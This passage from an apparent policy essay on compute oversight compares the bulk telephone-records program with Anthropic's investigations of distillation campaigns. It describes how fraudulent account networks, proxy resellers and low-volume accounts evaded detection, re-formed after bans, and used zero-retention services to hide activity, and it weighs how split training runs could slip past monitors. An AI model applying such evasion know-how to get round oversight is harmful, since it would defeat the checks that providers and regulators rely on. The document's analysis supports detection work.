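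The Board examined classified material and concluded in January 2014 that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It also knew of no case in which the program had directly helped uncover an unknown plot. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that three of the five members supported these conclusions and two disagreed. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, still joined ten of the twelve recommendations.

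The government answered that the program filled a gap exposed by the 2001 attacks. It was meant to reveal contacts between known and unknown terrorism suspects, particularly those inside the United States. FBI director Robert Mueller told Congress in June 2013 that it could have led investigators to one of the hijackers, who had telephoned a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. This is a reasonable example of how call records can link people, but it is weaker support for collecting everyone's records, because investigators who already knew the safe house's number could have asked telephone companies for calls to that number alone.

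The Board's finding doesn't rule out the possibility that the program was useful as insurance against a rare disaster, in which case a few years without a success would prove little. But that insurance required collecting a record of nearly every call that millions of people made. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, where the government could request them by search term.

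The program's method is more applicable to parallel structuring than to the other kinds. Analysts followed calls from a seed, and an overseer could similarly start with one suspicious training job and follow its heaviest data transfers to other jobs. The overseer's search would be much narrower, since a single hop might be enough. But the overseer would still need a seed, and Seferis and Fist's rate test could supply one only if the job was fast.

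The Board also had legal objections to the program. Medine explained that Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA collected records before there was any particular investigation. The Board found no basis in the statute for making companies hand over new records every day, as the program did. A regulator that wants routine compute records on customers it doesn't suspect of anything would therefore be wise to seek a law that explicitly authorizes this collection, instead of relying on a power to investigate.

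### The accounts behind distillation campaigns

Anthropic's work on fraudulent accounts is much closer to the problem of split training runs, because its investigators had to work out that many apparently separate customers were one. The accounts used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using Claude for it, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

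Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The post gives some of the evidence for each campaign.

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
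| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their platforms. Customers did not have to fill in a longer form for this. Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing records between customers, and the useful records were mostly ones that an online service creates anyway.

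Account records can help with this kind of comparison even when an evader lies. A provider that checks a made-up name against a company register may learn nothing, but two accounts that give the same made-up name or pay with the same card are probably connected. An overseer needs accurate information to find out who is behind the accounts, but not always to discover that they are linked to each other.

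Anthropic's investigators could examine what the accounts asked Claude to do, and the company says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. Each request looked harmless, but thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill, sent from hundreds of accounts, revealed the campaigns. A compute provider would not have the prompts, so it would have to identify suspicious jobs from their speed, size or network traffic.

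Anthropic doesn't say how long it took to detect any of the campaigns. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. American agencies say such activity goes back to at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), but that date covers six Chinese companies and several American models, so it doesn't show how long any one network went undetected.

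The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that the post defends. Outsiders can't check its logs. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA make similar allegations in their report, which adds some support, but they may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and its American competitors.

### Bans, identity checks and a network of 20,000 accounts

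After the February investigation, Anthropic tightened verification for education accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most. By September, its systems could also require users to prove their identity when there were signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Most customers therefore never have to provide identity documents for this purpose, which is similar to asking compute customers about their owners only after a warning sign.

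The campaigns grew anyway. The September report attributes further activity to seven Chinese developers. The largest campaign, by people affiliated with Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes an earlier letter to the US Senate, in which Anthropic said Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts from April to June. Some of the increase is probably new traffic in July, but Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba after writing the letter, since a first count of linked accounts can miss many of them.

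Bans had limited effect on their own. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts supplied Alibaba's access, and when Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts before acting, so that it can deal with the whole operation at once. A compute regulator might have an easier time, because a developer that loses a large cluster halfway through training has to find thousands of other chips, which is harder and more expensive than opening another Claude account.

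Many of the accounts belonged to resellers. In the February post, Anthropic describes one proxy network (a service that forwards other people's requests) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network spread its traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. This is a documented case of mass account fraud on cloud platforms, although the accounts bought access to a finished model, not the computing power that training requires.

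Linking such accounts identifies the reseller more easily than the customer. Anthropic found that some of the accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An overseer who attributed all of a reseller's traffic to one customer would have merged three competitors. In compute records, the same mistake could make separate customers' work look like a single training run above the reporting threshold, so the overseer would need the reseller's own records before drawing a conclusion.

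Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, according to Anthropic. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. Limits on individual accounts wouldn't have solved the problem. A monitor that looked only for heavy users would have missed most of the accounts, for the same reason that a high recording threshold misses the parts of a split training run.

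Another case in the September report directly concerns data minimization. A platform gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. It used a "zero data retention" service, which doesn't keep the content of requests, to hide what the researchers were doing. Anthropic investigated after a safety filter blocked a request for help with a funding application for research on a more transmissible virus. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service, which presumably gave investigators more to examine. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days.

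Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention, along with information about accounts and institutions. That is reasonable for a company that has to judge the content of conversations. The conclusion doesn't extend to making compute providers keep customers' code, because an overseer can add up operations without it. The cases also show that people who want to avoid scrutiny will look for the service that keeps the fewest records, and a compute scheme that left out some providers would encourage the same behavior.

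### How the cases compare with compute records

| System | Number of subjects | How rare the target was | Which data were useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | About 20 million reports a year | Most describe lawful business | Broad records, mostly searched after someone had become a suspect |
| Suspicious-activity reports | 4.7 million reports a year | Less rare, because a bank has already seen something odd | Targeted reports from institutions that know the customer |
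| Bulk telephone records | Nearly all calls handled by certain companies | Extremely rare | Broad records, searched from approved numbers; the Board found no concrete difference |
| Anthropic's account investigations | All of Claude's users, in principle | Few organizations, but thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges | Routine logs on many customers, followed by a close look at suspicious groups |

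Compute records would cover far fewer customers than the first three systems, at most about 250,000 over 18 months if records started at 10^24 operations. A small team could review a few hundred flagged customers individually, which nobody can do with 20 million cash reports.

However, the targets may be so rare that most flags are false alarms. Split runs would also leave fewer traces than the distillation campaigns did. A distillation campaign with thousands of accounts repeats the same behavior so often that a pattern becomes obvious, whereas a training run split among three providers may involve only three accounts, leaving an analyst nothing to compare until the providers match their records. Anthropic's success is therefore stronger evidence about catching evaders who need many accounts than about catching those who need only a few good ones.

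Payment details, IP addresses and timing would also help link compute accounts, since compute providers hold the same kinds of records. But these records reveal more about a customer than a total of hours and operations does, and they are among the first that a strict retention limit would delete. If a provider erased access logs after a few months, an investigator looking at a sequential run might have the compute totals for every part but no technical evidence that the parts belonged together. Providers could reduce this loss by keeping logs longer only for customers already flagged for their speed or total.

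Anthropic also shares technical indicators of suspected activity with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. This is closer to the exchanges about risky customers that EU law allows between banks than to a joint search of everyone's records. It gives some support to Seferis and Fist's hope that providers might begin sharing voluntarily. But Anthropic had a strong motive, because the fraud helped its competitors. A cloud company that earns tens of millions of dollars from one part of a split run has a reason not to ask questions, and may act only when an enforced law requires it, as banks did.

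### Whether anyone has split a training run to avoid a rule

None of these investigations confirmed a case of compute structuring, and it is still unknown whether a developer has ever split a training run to stay below a compute threshold. The bank and telephone programs were not meant to find such cases, and Anthropic's two reports describe people extracting answers from a model, not dividing a training run.

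This evidence includes no case of a training run split to evade oversight. That is only a weak sign that such splitting is rare, because compute providers have no general duty to look for it and a successful evader would have no reason to announce it.

Developers may also have had little reason to split training runs to evade compute thresholds, since the laws that set them are so new. Enforcement could give them a reason, as it did for bank customers who split transactions to avoid reporting. If a regulator waits for a confirmed case before asking providers to keep records, the records it needs for that case might never have been made.
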